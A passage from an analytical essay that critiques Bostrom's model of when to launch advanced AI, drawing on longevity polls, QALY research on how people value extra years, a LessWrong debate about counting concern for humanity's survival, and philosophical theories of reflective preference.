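Most respondents (68%) thought that other people would choose to live to 120. Some may have wanted the treatment themselves but felt it sounded greedy, and found it easier to say that others would want it. Or they may have had a low opinion of other people. The poll doesn't show which explanation is right, but the first would mean the 56% overstates how many people would refuse the treatment if a doctor offered it.

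The Pew question mentioned slower ageing and more years, but not good health, so respondents who pictured thirty extra years in a nursing home had a good reason to say no. Answers seem to change a great deal when good health is guaranteed. In an informal online poll of Americans in 2025, 66% said they would choose to live forever "in perfect health and youth", and 14% said they would not. That question also let people assume they could change their minds if they got bored, which removes another reason for refusing, so guaranteed health may not explain the whole difference. The two polls were also twelve years apart and used different samples and methods.

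A newer survey had similar results. *National Geographic* commissioned a poll of 1,000 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender and region. *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026) reports that 61% would pause their biological age at a particular year if they could. But 64% would choose a shorter life with guaranteed freedom from physical and mental decline over a longer life with frailty. These answers are consistent, since both express a dislike of decline. They are also consistent with Bostrom's scenario, in which medicine restores youthful health and nobody has to choose between a longer life and a healthier one.

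Respondents were less enthusiastic when extra years required sacrifices. McKeever reports what people would give up for a safe, approved treatment that added ten healthy years to their lives. A third would give up alcohol, 16% would delay retirement, 15% would give up their favourite food and 9% would leave their relationship. Nearly a fifth would give up nothing.

Taken literally, some of these refusals imply very odd values. Suppose a man expects to live 40 more years and wouldn't give up his favourite food to live another ten. If he counts every year equally, he thinks 40 years with the food are at least as good as 50 without it, so the food must supply at least a fifth of the value of his life. If he discounts the future at 3% a year, it only has to supply a tenth, which is still a lot for one food. He probably thought about the question for a few seconds. If he did mean his answer, he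 cares very little about years that far away, and would care little about most of the benefit in a timing model.

In the same survey, 72% were also concerned about the risks of new longevity technologies. After hearing that the risks might include cancer, 48% wanted trials to proceed only with extreme caution and 13% wanted them to proceed rapidly. People who refuse a longevity drug may therefore do so because they have doubts about the drug, just as people who refuse cryonics may doubt that they would be revived.

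### The time trade-off and the standard gamble

Health economists ask more precise questions. Ruth's weight of 0.8 for a year with a painful hip could come from a time trade-off. An interviewer offers her ten years with the hip or a shorter life in full health, and adjusts the shorter life until she can't choose between them. If that happens at eight years, the weight is 0.8. Both options in this choice are certain. In a standard gamble, Ruth chooses between living with the hip and having an operation that either restores full health or kills her at once. If she would have the operation only when its chance of success was at least 90%, the weight is 0.9.

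The launch of advanced AI looks much more like the standard gamble. Researchers can use a similar gamble, with health held constant, to learn how people value length of life. One study offered testicular cancer patients a choice between a certain four years in good health and an even chance of ten years or immediate death. The median patient found the two equally attractive. On Bostrom's curve, which raises years to the power 1 − gamma, this implies a gamma of 0.24.

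It could also imply a gamma of zero, because people often treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. A patient who reacts to a 50% chance as though it were 40% would value the gamble at four years even if every year counted equally for her. A modeller would then be wrong to attribute her caution to the falling value of extra years.

### Where the gamma of 0.26 comes from

Bleichrodt and Pinto, in *The Validity of QALYs under Non-Expected Utility*, designed an experiment that avoids this problem. They interviewed 51 economics students in Barcelona and asked them to imagine having either disease A or disease B, with equal chances. One treatment would give them 55 years of life if they had A and none if they had B. The other would give them 45 years if they had A and some number of years if they had B. Each student named the number that made the two treatments equally good.

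The median answer was 2.3 years, so gaining 2.3 years under disease B made up for losing ten years under disease A. The interviewer then improved the first treatment so that under disease B it also gave as many years as the student had answered, and asked how many years the second treatment must now give. After six rounds the median answers were as follows.

| Round | Years needed under disease B | Increase from the round before |
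|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 12.3 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 17.3 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 22.6 | 5.3 |

Each increase makes up for the same loss of ten years under disease A, so all six increases have the same value to the student. Yet the sixth is more than twice as long as the first, which means later years are worth less than earlier ones. The result doesn't depend on how students react to a 50% chance, because that chance applies equally to both treatments.

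Bleichrodt and Pinto excluded two students and fitted a power curve to each remaining student's answers. The average power was 0.74, which gives a gamma of 0.26. The standard deviation was 0.15, and about a quarter of the students valued every year equally. A second group of 32 students answered similar questions about life with back pain or migraine, and their average gammas were 0.19 and 0.25 respectively.

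The high value of gamma in Bostrom's paper, 0.35, matches a study of the Spanish public. In *A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models*, Abellán Perpiñán, Pinto Prades and colleagues first asked 977 people for time trade-offs about 43 health conditions, each lasting ten years. They then asked another 300 people about lives in which good and bad health followed one another, and tried to predict their answers from the first group's. When they counted every year equally, their predictions were significantly wrong for 34 of 41 conditions. When they raised the number of years to the power of 0.65, which corresponds to a gamma of 0.35, they were wrong for only nine. The study was published as *Towards a better QALY model* (Abellán-Perpiñán and Pinto-Prades, 2006).

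Nobody in the Spanish surveys had to gamble, so Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues say that their curve cannot reflect risk aversion. It shows only that people value later years less, either because the years are later or because people already have many others. Bleichrodt and Pinto likewise say that discounting could plausibly explain the shape of their students' curve. Bostrom treats gamma as a measure of risk aversion and also discounts future years at 3%. Using both numbers in one model probably counts some of people's impatience twice. With a 3% discount rate and no improvement in quality of life, adding a gamma of 0.26 lowers the now-or-never threshold from 44% to 35%, and part of that reduction may come from this double counting.

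The estimate also depends on how researchers phrase the question. *Quality-Adjusted Life-Years without Constant Proportionality* gives an overall power of 0.415, or a gamma of 0.585. The power was 0.403 when the questions stated lifespans in days and 0.654 when they stated them in years. A year and 365 days are the same length, although questions in days may also concern shorter periods. Questions in years are closer to what a timing model needs, and their gamma of 0.346 is almost the same as the Spanish study's. Still, none of these estimates is a fixed fact about how people value life.

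### From 25 years to 1,400

No question in the Barcelona experiment involved an unusually long life. A twenty-year-old who lived another 55 years would die at 75. The highest median answer in either group was 25.3 years, for life with back pain, and a life of 1,400 years is about 55 times as long. The longest period in the Spanish surveys was ten years.

Extending the power curve that far assumes that people apply the same proportions at every scale. On this assumption, someone who would give up one year out of ten for better health would also give up 140 out of 1,400. Someone who would risk immediate death for a chance to turn four years into ten would take the same risk to turn 400 years into 1,000. This may be true, but no one has faced these choices with centuries left to live, and a person with 400 good years ahead might refuse the risk because she had too much to lose.

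The choice of curve matters more than the value of gamma. Bleichrodt and Pinto also fitted an exponential curve, on which each further year is worth a constant percentage less than the one before, and it fitted their data about as well as the power curve. Combining its average parameter for good health with the final median answer of 22.6 years gives a loss of roughly 4.6% a year. The two curves are almost the same over the first two decades, but they imply very different thresholds for someone choosing between exactly 40 years without AI and exactly 1,400 after a successful launch.

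| Curve fitted to the students' answers | Value of 1,400 years compared with 40 | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Power curve, gamma of 0.26 | 13.9 times | 93% |
| Exponential curve, 4.6% a year | 1.2 times | 16% |

On the exponential curve, a person gets most of the possible value of life from the first 40 years, and even an infinite lifespan would add only a fifth. The students' answers therefore don't support a threshold of 93% any better than one of 16%. The Spanish study favours the power curve, which is one reason Bostrom uses that curve, but the study compared lives that differed only in their first year.

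Bostrom reduces the problem by applying his curve to discounted years. At a 3% discount rate, with life twice as good after the launch, 1,400 years shrink to the equivalent of about 65, which is less than three times the longest median answer. He also tries an exponential curve, but sets it to match a gamma of 0.26 at 65 years. Its value falls by only 0.4% a year, less than a tenth of the rate that fits the students. His finding that the two curves give similar dates is therefore little evidence about the dates he would get from the exponential curve that people's answers support.

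### Flipping a coin for a longer life

A value of gamma is easier to judge as a coin flip in which heads multiplies a person's remaining years and tails kills them at once. A person with a gamma of 0.26 should accept the flip if heads multiplies their remaining years by at least 2 raised to the power 1/0.74, or about 2.55. The cancer patients needed a factor of 2.5. The next table gives the equivalent for someone with 40 years left, along with the threshold for a launch that would offer 1,400 years.

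| Gamma | Years that heads must offer | Acceptable-risk threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 97% |
| 0.15 | 90 | 95% |
| 0.26 | 102 | 93% |
| 0.35 | 116 | 90% |
| 0.585 | 210 | 77% |
| 0.8 | 1,280 | 51% |

Bostrom remarks that few people would risk death on a coin flip to double their remaining lives, which is consistent with his gamma of 0.26. At that gamma, someone with 40 years left would refuse the flip if heads gave them 80 years, or even 81, but would accept it for 102. A healthy thirty-year-old would then stake her life on a coin for the chance to reach 132, and it is hard to believe that many would. If she refused unless heads gave her at least 400 years, her gamma would be about 0.7 and her threshold for a launch would be 66%.

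The cancer patients' choices are the best evidence that people would accept the lower offer. However, they were choosing between four years and ten, and a person who expects to die within four years has less to lose than one who expects to live for forty. The power curve treats these two people identically. A cheap survey could test this assumption by asking healthy people of different ages about coin flips for several lifespans.

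Many people would refuse to flip the coin whatever they stood to gain. Bleichrodt and Pinto ruled out curves with a gamma of 1 or more because a person with such a curve would never accept any risk of death. That is a good reason to reject those curves as descriptions of someone's whole life, but a weaker reason to dismiss a refusal of this gamble. People who cross roads and undergo operations may still think a 50% chance of death is different in kind.

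### Hospital patients over eighty

One argument against very long lives, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, is that a person can have had enough of life. On this view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living far beyond that adds little. Bostrom replies that old age now brings illness, loneliness and the loss of independence, so people may be tired of those things rather than of life. His evidence includes a study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged eighty and over, most of whom would give up no more than one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

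The patients who were still alive a year later answered again, and they would give up even less time. They had reached an age at which they should have had enough of life, and most were ill enough to be in hospital, yet they wanted to keep almost every month. Their answers contrast with the 64% in the *National Geographic* survey who would accept a shorter life to avoid decline. The adults in that survey were mostly imagining a decline that the patients had already experienced, so the patients' answers are better evidence of what life is like after decline begins.

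The patients' answers do not show that they wanted centuries more. The question offered at most a year, and a person can cling to the next eleven months without wanting the next eleven decades. It also measured how much they wanted better health, and someone who refuses to trade time may simply have grown used to her condition. (The survivors were probably the healthier patients, too, so their second answers may not represent what the others would have said.)

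The study also raises a problem for the assumption, in several of Bostrom's models, that life after the launch is twice as good. Most of the patients valued a year in their current health at eleven-twelfths or more of a healthy year, so better health alone could improve each of their years by at most 9%. At a discount rate of 3% and a gamma of 0.26, doubling the quality of life gives a now-or-never threshold of 61%, while a 9% improvement gives 39%. The rest of the doubling would have to come from wealth, freedom, company or pleasures that nobody has yet experienced, and a time trade-off about health cannot measure how much people would value those.

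### Capping the prize at the lifespan people want

A modeller who takes the polls at face value could stop counting years at the age people say they want to reach. The average person in Bostrom's model is about thirty and has 40 years left without AI. If she wants to live to 120, a successful launch is worth 90 more years to her instead of 1,400, and her threshold falls from 97% to 56%. The table assumes that she is certain to reach the age she wants after a successful launch.

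| Age she wants to reach | Further years counted | Threshold, every year equal | Threshold, gamma of 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60 | 33% | 26% |
| 100 | 70 | 43% | 34% |
| 120 | 90 | 56% | 45% |
| 150 | 120 | 67% | 56% |
| No limit | 1,400 | 97% | 93% |

The median American in the Pew poll wanted to live to 90, so the first row describes her best. Its 33% threshold is about a third of the one in Bostrom's simplest model, but far above the 5% chance of catastrophe that the median AI researcher gave in 2023. A launch could therefore still be worth the risk for someone who wants only a normal long life, if she accepts the researchers' estimate and considers only her own years.

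In the worked case, where the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes 5% of it a year, capping the wanted lifespan at 120 lengthens the best delay from 8.8 years to about 11. A cap of 100 lengthens it to about 12, and launching then is only slightly better than never launching. With a cap of 90, never launching is best, because by the time the risk has fallen far enough, too few wanted years are left to gain. The assumption of a constant death rate biases these results somewhat towards never launching, because it gives people another 40 years on average however long they have already waited.

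The cap also changes who has most to gain. Ruth is seventy and can expect fifteen more years, so if she wants to reach 90, a successful launch would give her only five more, and her threshold is 25%. An 88-year-old who can expect four more years will probably pass 90 anyway, so he gains no extra years in the capped model, although in the uncapped models he is among those with the strongest reason to hurry.

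All of these figures treat each year beyond the chosen age as worthless, which goes further than most respondents did. Someone who names 90 as her ideal may be picturing the health of today's ninety-year-olds, and on reflection she might choose a different number if she expected to feel thirty at that age. The cap also leaves out quality of life. If each year after a launch were twice as good, her threshold of 33% would double, even though she lived no longer than she had asked to.

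Someone who wants to stop at 90 would lose nothing by having more years available if she were free to stop then. But the uncapped models count all 1,400 years as a benefit to her, whether or not she would use them. A pollster could narrow this gap by promising lasting youth and the freedom to end treatment at any time, then asking at what age she expects she would stop.

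## Whether living people's interests include other people and humanity's survival

A pollster who asks Ruth at what age she would end her treatment learns what she wants for herself. She may also want her granddaughter to grow old and humanity to survive after they both die. A modeller can count these wishes without giving any weight to people who do not yet exist, because Ruth is alive now. Bostrom's formulas leave such wishes out, and readers of his paper argued on LessWrong in 2026 about how much that matters.

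### The dispute on LessWrong

Jan Kulveit listed things that ordinary people want but a count of life-years omits: happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that concern for children favours waiting, but replied that concern for parents favours hurrying. He added that AI could make the world easier to understand, and that most people already use devices they can't explain. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of which launch date minimises the risk of extinction, which he had left for future work.

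Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, was much harsher. He compared the paper's standpoint to that of someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't mind killing other people to avoid it. He argued that existing people care about the future of humanity, so a model that leaves this out misdescribes what they want. He was confident that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if the people now alive lived happily until they died. Caring less about future generations than about one's own, he argued, is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

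One reader who defended the paper doubted that this makes much practical difference. If most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, then counting their preferences will give nearly the same launch date as counting their welfare. As evidence that they do, the defender cited falling birth rates, how people save, the short time horizons of politics and a psychological study of attitudes to extinction. The defender conceded that everyone has some concern for posterity, but said it would have to be very strong to outweigh a person's interest in whether she gets Alzheimer's disease or her parents die.

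Another reader suggested counting the concern directly, so that each living person who cares about humanity's long-run survival adds one vote for it. This keeps the person-affecting view and drops only the assumption that people's welfare is all that matters about them. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström similarly objects that he is alive and cares about future generations, yet Bostrom's analysis leaves out his concern because its section on caring for others covers only people alive today.

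### Whether love for parents cancels love for children

Bostrom thinks concern for kin may come out as "roughly a wash", since the old love the young and the young love the old. At a catastrophe probability of 20%, as before, the best time to launch is now for Ruth and in about four years for her granddaughter. If each weighed the other's years as heavily as her own, they would agree on a date. In this example it would be today, because Ruth would at first lose about 44 expected years of life for each year of delay, while her granddaughter would gain only about 12.

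So Ruth would want any delay only if she weighed her granddaughter's years nearly four times as heavily as her own, or had four such grandchildren. (With a more realistic 2% yearly risk of death, she would want to wait two and a half years for her own sake.) Love for a grandchild is therefore a weaker explanation of "slow down" than it first appears, at least if Ruth thinks about the girl's prospects as the life-year model does.

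Bostrom's offset also requires parents and children to care about each other about equally. Many parents would do more for a young child than a grown child would do for an ageing parent, and if that is the usual pattern, concern for family favours waiting. He is probably right that this has little effect on the best date for everyone. But the offset applies only to people who are already alive. Nothing similarly offsets a wish for humanity to continue, because an earlier launch would not benefit dead ancestors.

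### Birth rates, savings and politics

Falling birth rates are poor evidence that people don't care whether humanity continues. A couple who stop at one child may be short of money, space or sleep, and their decision has no noticeable effect on whether the species survives. A couple with no children could still be appalled by the prospect of universal infertility. Birth rates also fell partly because far fewer children die, so parents who want two grown children no longer need to have five.

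Savings are also poor evidence of how much people value humanity's survival. Many people save too little even for their own retirement, so low saving doesn't show that they care about their own future but not about posterity. Bequests are limited evidence of concern for posterity, because most of the money goes to children and grandchildren who are already alive, and some of it is left over only because people don't know when they will die. Nobody can give humanity another thousand years by saving more, so how much people save doesn't show how much they would value those years.

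Habryka pointed out that governments plan decades ahead on climate change and expect to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on these things than on amenities for the present population, and may even harm future generations on balance by leaving them large debts. He thinks governments act more as if they served existing citizens than as if they served all possible future people equally, which is surely true, but Habryka had not denied it.

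The examples are ambiguous. A ten-year-old today will be in her eighties at the end of the century, so climate policy protects many people who are already alive. Voters prefer cheap fuel to lower emissions, as the defender says, partly because each country pays the full cost of its own cuts and gets only a small share of the benefit. Public debt is also hard to interpret, because later generations inherit roads, hospitals and knowledge along with it. Nuclear waste is the clearest case, since only people not yet born can gain from making a container last 300 years. It suggests that people care somewhat about strangers in the distant future when the cost is low, although present voters may simply dislike living near leaking waste.

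The defender also noted that few moral philosophers are longtermists, who think the effects of our actions on the far future matter most. This is beside the point, because a philosopher can reject that view and still think the end of humanity would be dreadful.

### Experiments on the badness of extinction

The defender's best evidence was a finding in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) that, when asked in the plainest way, people "do not find human extinction uniquely bad". The experiments, with 2,507 people in Britain and the United States, adapt a question from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Respondents compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. They then said whether the first two outcomes or the last two differed more in badness. Schubert and colleagues counted people who chose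 the last two as finding extinction uniquely bad.

In the main experiment they varied the description between groups, with the following approximate results.

| What respondents compared | Share who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| 80% or 100% of people die, with nothing said about the future | 23% |
| 80% or 100% of zebras die | 44% |
| 80% or 100% of people become sterile, and nobody dies | 47% |
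| 80% or 100% of people die, with a reminder that humanity would recover in one case and be gone for ever in the other | 50% |
| The same, but the recovery leads to a long future far better than the present | 77% |

The defender quoted only the first group's result. Reminding respondents that extinction is permanent, which they all already knew, doubled the share, and promising a very good future more than tripled it. The figures for zebras and sterility suggest that the first group's share was so low because respondents who picture billions of people dying focus on those deaths and think less about what comes afterwards.

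People who answered no may still care a great deal about humanity's survival. Suppose a respondent counts every death equally and adds something for the end of humanity. If killing 80% of people is 80 units of badness, killing the other 20% adds 20 units plus whatever she assigns to the end of humanity itself. She will call extinction uniquely bad only if that extra amount is more than 60 units. If she thinks the end of humanity is as bad, in itself, as the deaths of half the people alive, she would be among the 77% who said no. The question can therefore identify very strong concern for posterity but can't distinguish moderate concern from none. Real respondents probably did not do this sum, and they were judging how bad an outcome is for the world, which may differ from what they would give up to avoid it.

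The last row is the most relevant to a timing model that allows for delay. If a launch next year kills everyone, humanity loses the future that a safer, later launch could have brought, and on Bostrom's assumptions that future would be far better than the present. If the alternative is never to launch, the fourth row is more relevant.

Later work suggests that this concern has limits. In *How Important Is the End of Humanity?*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,541 people in the United States and China across six studies. Respondents wanted society to spend far more on preventing extinction, but they ranked it as one important problem among several. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and thought it would have to be around 30% before prevention became the highest priority. Giving people arguments did little to change these judgments. The results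 fit both Habryka's claim that the concern is real and widespread and the defender's claim that it competes with other things. Still, the best plan in Bostrom's worked case is to launch at a risk of 32%, slightly above the level at which the median American would put preventing extinction first. Some of the respondents' concern was presumably for their own lives, which the life-year model already counts.

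### Projects that need a future

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that people depend on humanity's future more than they realise. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) he asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. In a second case, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone has become infertile, so humanity will die out without anyone dying early. Scheffler predicts that many activities would seem pointless. A researcher might give up looking for a cancer treatment that would take fifty years to develop, and others might lose interest in reforming institutions, writing history or composing music.

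We all know that we and everybody we love will die, and we carry on with our lives regardless. Scheffler concludes that if learning that no strangers will live after us would shake us more, then in one respect the existence of those strangers matters more to us than our own survival. He thinks this is not simply altruism, because people take part in traditions and projects that extend beyond their own lives, and much of the value they find in them depends on somebody continuing them.

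Scheffler's prediction is plausible for cancer research but much less so for friendship, relief from pain or a good meal. The comparison with ordinary death is also uneven, because people have had their whole lives to get used to being mortal, whereas universal infertility would come as a shock. And everyone knows that humanity will end at some point, perhaps in billions of years, but they don't find this upsetting. So if Scheffler is right, people may need only that humanity doesn't end soon, which is easier to include in a model than a wish for an endless future.

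Unlike the infertility case, an AI launch that kills everyone at once leaves nobody to find life pointless. The loss Scheffler describes would come earlier, among people who expected such a launch and cared less about their work as a result. After a successful launch, the people now living might carry on their own projects for centuries. Scheffler's argument gives them a reason to want humanity to continue, but it is less clear that it requires new generations if the people now living no longer age.

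### Adding humanity's survival to the formula

A modeller can include a person's wish for humanity to survive by adding one term to the formula for choosing between launching now and never launching. Let the value of her remaining life without AI be 1, and let *R* be the value to her of life after a successful launch. In Bostrom's simplest case, she would live 1,400 years after a successful launch and 40 without AI, so *R* is 35. Let *h* be the value she places on humanity's survival, in the same units. If she would give up at most a tenth of her remaining life to prevent universal infertility, *h* is 0.1.

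If AI never arrives and humanity continues, she gets 1 + h. If the launch succeeds she gets R + h, and if it fails she gets nothing. Launching now is better when (1 − p)(R + h) is greater than 1 + h, which gives

p < (R − 1)/(R + h)

When *h* is zero, this is the original formula. The table includes 0.6 because a respondent in the experiment by Schubert and colleagues would switch to calling extinction uniquely bad at that value, if she valued all lives equally and had an average number of years left to live.

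| Assumptions about her own life | R | h = 0 | h = 0.1 | h = 0.6 | h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years, every year equal | 35 | 97% | 97% | 96% | 92% |
| 3% discount rate, later life twice as good | 3.58 | 72% | 70% | 62% | 46% |
| The same, with a gamma of 0.26 | 2.57 | 61% | 59% | 50% | 34% |
| 3% discount rate, equal quality | 1.79 | 44% | 42% | 33% | 21% |
| She wants to live to 90 and no longer | 1.5 | 33% | 31% | 24% | 14% |

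A modest concern for posterity makes very little difference in the first row, where 1,400 years of her own life far outweigh it. It matters much more for someone who discounts the future or doesn't want centuries of extra life. The critics on LessWrong were therefore right that the omission matters, but it isn't why the 97% figure is so extreme. In the first row, *h* would have to be 33 to bring the threshold down to 50%. Habryka objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity on a slim chance of immortality. On the simple count, this is true for any gamble with a better than 3% chance of success.

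No sacrifice a person could make today would show that her *h* is that high. If she would die to save humanity, her *h* is at least 1, but she has only one ordinary life to give, so her willingness can't show whether *h* is 1 or 33. A modeller would have to ask her what she would do if she already had 1,400 years left to live.

The formula assumes that humanity will survive if AI never arrives. Bostrom disputes this because wars, engineered diseases and other technologies could also end humanity, and a well-designed superintelligence might prevent such disasters. If humanity had only an 80% chance of surviving without AI and was safe after a successful launch, the threshold in the fourth row for someone with an *h* of 2 would rise from 21% to 31%. Under these assumptions, a person who cared only about humanity's survival would launch at any risk below 20%. Binder's *A simple model of AGI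 deployment risk* (2021) similarly found that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity and that selfish actors should accept higher risks.

Other wishes about the world can be added in the same way. One LessWrong reader observed that many people regard the pursuit of immortality as hubris and might dislike a transformed society nearly as much as the end of humanity. If such a person attached her *h* of 0.6 to the present way of life, a successful launch would destroy what she valued, just as a failed one would, and her threshold in the fourth row would be 11% instead of 33%.

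Unlike the rest of the formula, the new term still counts for someone who dies before launch. She gets no extra years of life, but her wish for humanity to survive can still come true. In Bostrom's worked case, which otherwise counts only life-years and assumes no other dangers to humanity, an *h* of 0.6 lengthens the best delay only from 8.8 years to 9.1. An *h* of 10 lengthens it to about 13.5 years, and an *h* of 35, which values humanity's survival as much as a 1,400-year life, lengthens it to about 24.5.

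A reader who recoded the model in Bostrom's first appendix supposed that people would sacrifice 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations, and looked for the latest launch they would then accept. In the worked case, this moves the launch from 8.8 years to about 22 and cuts the risk from 32% to 16%. Life expectancy at the best launch date is 774 years, so the sacrifice is 77 years, almost twice what the average person has left today. The result depends heavily on whether people would give up a tenth of the years they have left or a tenth of the years they might get, and no survey has covered this question.

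### Swapping a shared risk for certain deaths

Another objection from the same reader builds on the fact that a 97% chance of killing everyone and the certain death of 97% of people have the same value in the simple model. Each gives people an average of 42 more years of life, slightly more than the 40 they have now. Bostrom allows for both in a footnote, where the catastrophe probability can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch.

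The reader then argues that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the shared gamble is worse than killing 97% of people to benefit the rest, because the survivors of the killing could rebuild. Since the killing is monstrous, the shared gamble must be at least as bad. The reader tried to head off replies by letting the victims be chosen at random, or in clusters so that families and friends live or die together. The objection also applies to the more careful models. In the worked case, a launch with a 32% risk of killing everyone scores the same as one that certainly kills about 2.6 billion people.

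Bostrom replied that the outcomes are unequal. He added that killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the outcomes match on every measure in the model.

This reply weakens the second step. If the certain killing is monstrous because it sacrifices some people for others, the comparison doesn't show that the shared gamble is monstrous too, since nobody in the gamble gains from anyone else's death. But the first step still holds, as the extra term shows. For someone with an *h* of 0.6, humanity's survival is worth 24 years, so never launching is worth 64 in total. The certain death of 97% of people scores 66, because humanity continues, while the shared gamble scores about 43.

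So with a concern for humanity added, the model rules out the shared gamble but still permits the mass killing. A modeller who finds the killing monstrous, as most people surely would, needs something else to rule it out, such as a rule against killing or a dislike of extreme inequality.

### Counting the same life twice

A model that counts people's wishes about others may count some lives more than once. Ruth's interest in staying alive is already in the total. If the model also adds her four grandchildren's wishes that she stay alive, her life counts for more than that of a man of the same age with no family. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this objection to utilitarianism in the 1970s. He argued that if people who never swim support a new pool because they admire swimmers, counting their support gives each swimmer's wish extra weight.

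The objection has less force against *h*. A person-affecting model gives future people no weight in their own right, so including a living person's wish that they exist does not count anything twice. Double counting can still arise if a survey asks people how much they would give to prevent extinction, because they will also think of their own deaths and their children's, which the model already includes. A question about universal infertility comes much closer to isolating the wish, because infertility would harm living people only by leaving them unable to have children.

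Excluding all wishes about others would also be odd. If a father would accept a shorter life so that his daughter can have a longer one, her longer life is part of what he wants. One way to count such wishes without giving extra weight to people whom many others love is to let concern for others affect the date each person would choose, and then weight everyone's choice equally.

### Whether it is good for the person who wants it

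Even if Ruth wants humanity to survive, its survival may not make her life go better. If welfare consists of experience, nothing that happens after her death can affect it, and only her hopes and fears while she lives would count. If welfare consists of satisfied preferences, humanity's survival does seem to benefit her, but a case described by Parfit casts doubt on that theory. He imagines meeting a stranger with a serious illness and wanting her to recover. She recovers long afterwards, and he never hears of it. It is hard to believe that her recovery makes his life go better.

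Many philosophers respond by counting only preferences about a person's own life. That would exclude an idle wish that humanity flourish, but Scheffler's examples suggest that some preferences about humanity's future would still count. Suppose Ruth has spent thirty years restoring a woodland that will take a century to mature. If everyone dies next year, the main thing she worked for will have failed, and it makes sense to count that as a loss in her life even though she won't be there to notice it. For someone with no such project, a modeller of welfare might reasonably set *h* at or near zero.

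A modeller who wants to know which date living people would choose, rather than which is best for them, does not need to settle whether the recovery of Parfit's stranger benefits the person who hoped for it. Ruth might vote to wait for the sake of people she will never meet, knowing that waiting does nothing for her, and her vote would still express her preference.

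## What people would want on reflection

If Ruth votes to delay AI development, her vote shows what she wants now. She might want something else after a month of study, and a modeller who relies on reflective preferences has to say which of her present attitudes that study should change.

### Reasons for correcting a preference

The easiest case is a preference based on a false belief. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist Harsanyi describes Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he thinks it is the best one. B would do nothing for him, but medicine A would help. A doctor who gave him B would follow his request and leave him ill. Someone who turns down a longer life because she expects decades in a nursing home makes a similar mistake, if Bostrom is right about what medicine could do.

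Framing effects are harder to correct. Barbara McNeil and colleagues found in 1982 that doctors' choice between surgery and radiation for lung cancer depended on how the surgical risk was worded. When told that 90% of patients survive the first month, 84% of the doctors chose surgery, but only 50% did when told that 10% die in the first month. Both statements report the same fact, so a doctor could not use further information to work out which choice reflected his real preference.

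People are also impatient in ways they later regret. Bostrom describes someone who resolves to swim and then balks at entering the cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be about 50% a minute to explain this, and nobody discounts the rest of their life at that rate.

Finally, people may stop wanting what they think they can't have. The philosopher Jon Elster calls this an adaptive preference and illustrates it with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Since nobody has lived much past 120, contentment with eighty or ninety years could be wisdom or an adaptive preference, and people may express both in the same words.

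### True preferences and informed desires

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi distinguishes a person's manifest preferences, which show in behaviour, from their true preferences. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Under his principle of preference autonomy, what is good for a person depends ultimately only on that person's own wants. Saying that someone wants something bad for them therefore means that this want conflicts with their other preferences. Harsanyi would base social decisions on true preferences, but he admits that we often lack reliable information about manifest preferences and know even less about true ones.

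Harsanyi's later paper applies the idea to a drug addict. If the addict concludes after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug, that judgment is his informed preference, even if he gives in to the next urge. Harsanyi accepts the opposite conclusion too, if the addict reaches it after equally careful thought. The paper also mentions Sigmund Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he preferred to think clearly in torment, a choice few doctors would have guessed.

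In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposes testing desires with a procedure instead of imagining a perfect reasoner. A person repeatedly calls to mind the available facts that bear on a desire, as vividly as possible and at the right moment, and the desire is rational if it survives. Brandt expects this procedure, which he calls cognitive psychotherapy, to weaken desires that come from false beliefs, a few atypical experiences, or attitudes that parents and teachers passed on without good grounds. For example, a lifelong horror of medical technology after one bad operation might fade. But Velleman (1988) pointed out that a person can picture the same facts in different ways. Ruth may want AI sooner if she watches a film about people dying of dementia than if she reads the same facts as statistics, and Brandt's procedure does not determine which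 presentation is ideal.

Peter Railton defines a person's good as "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he had full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning (quoted in Loeb 1995). This idealized self acts as an adviser to the actual one. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids.

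The adviser is choosing for the actual Lonnie, who lacks the adviser's knowledge. In the case of AI timing, a fully informed Ruth might not mind living through a launch with a 5% risk of catastrophe, but she would know that the actual Ruth would lie awake for months beforehand. On Railton's view, she should take those months into account.

### Extrapolating the wishes of everyone

Unlike Harsanyi, Brandt and Railton, who wrote about people, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what a superintelligent machine should aim at. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he proposed that it should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The forecast also assumes that people had grown up further together, so it includes what they would learn from one another.

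Yudkowsky's simplest example is a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Most people would say that Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky then describes three ways harder cases can go wrong, and all three could arise in Ruth's case.

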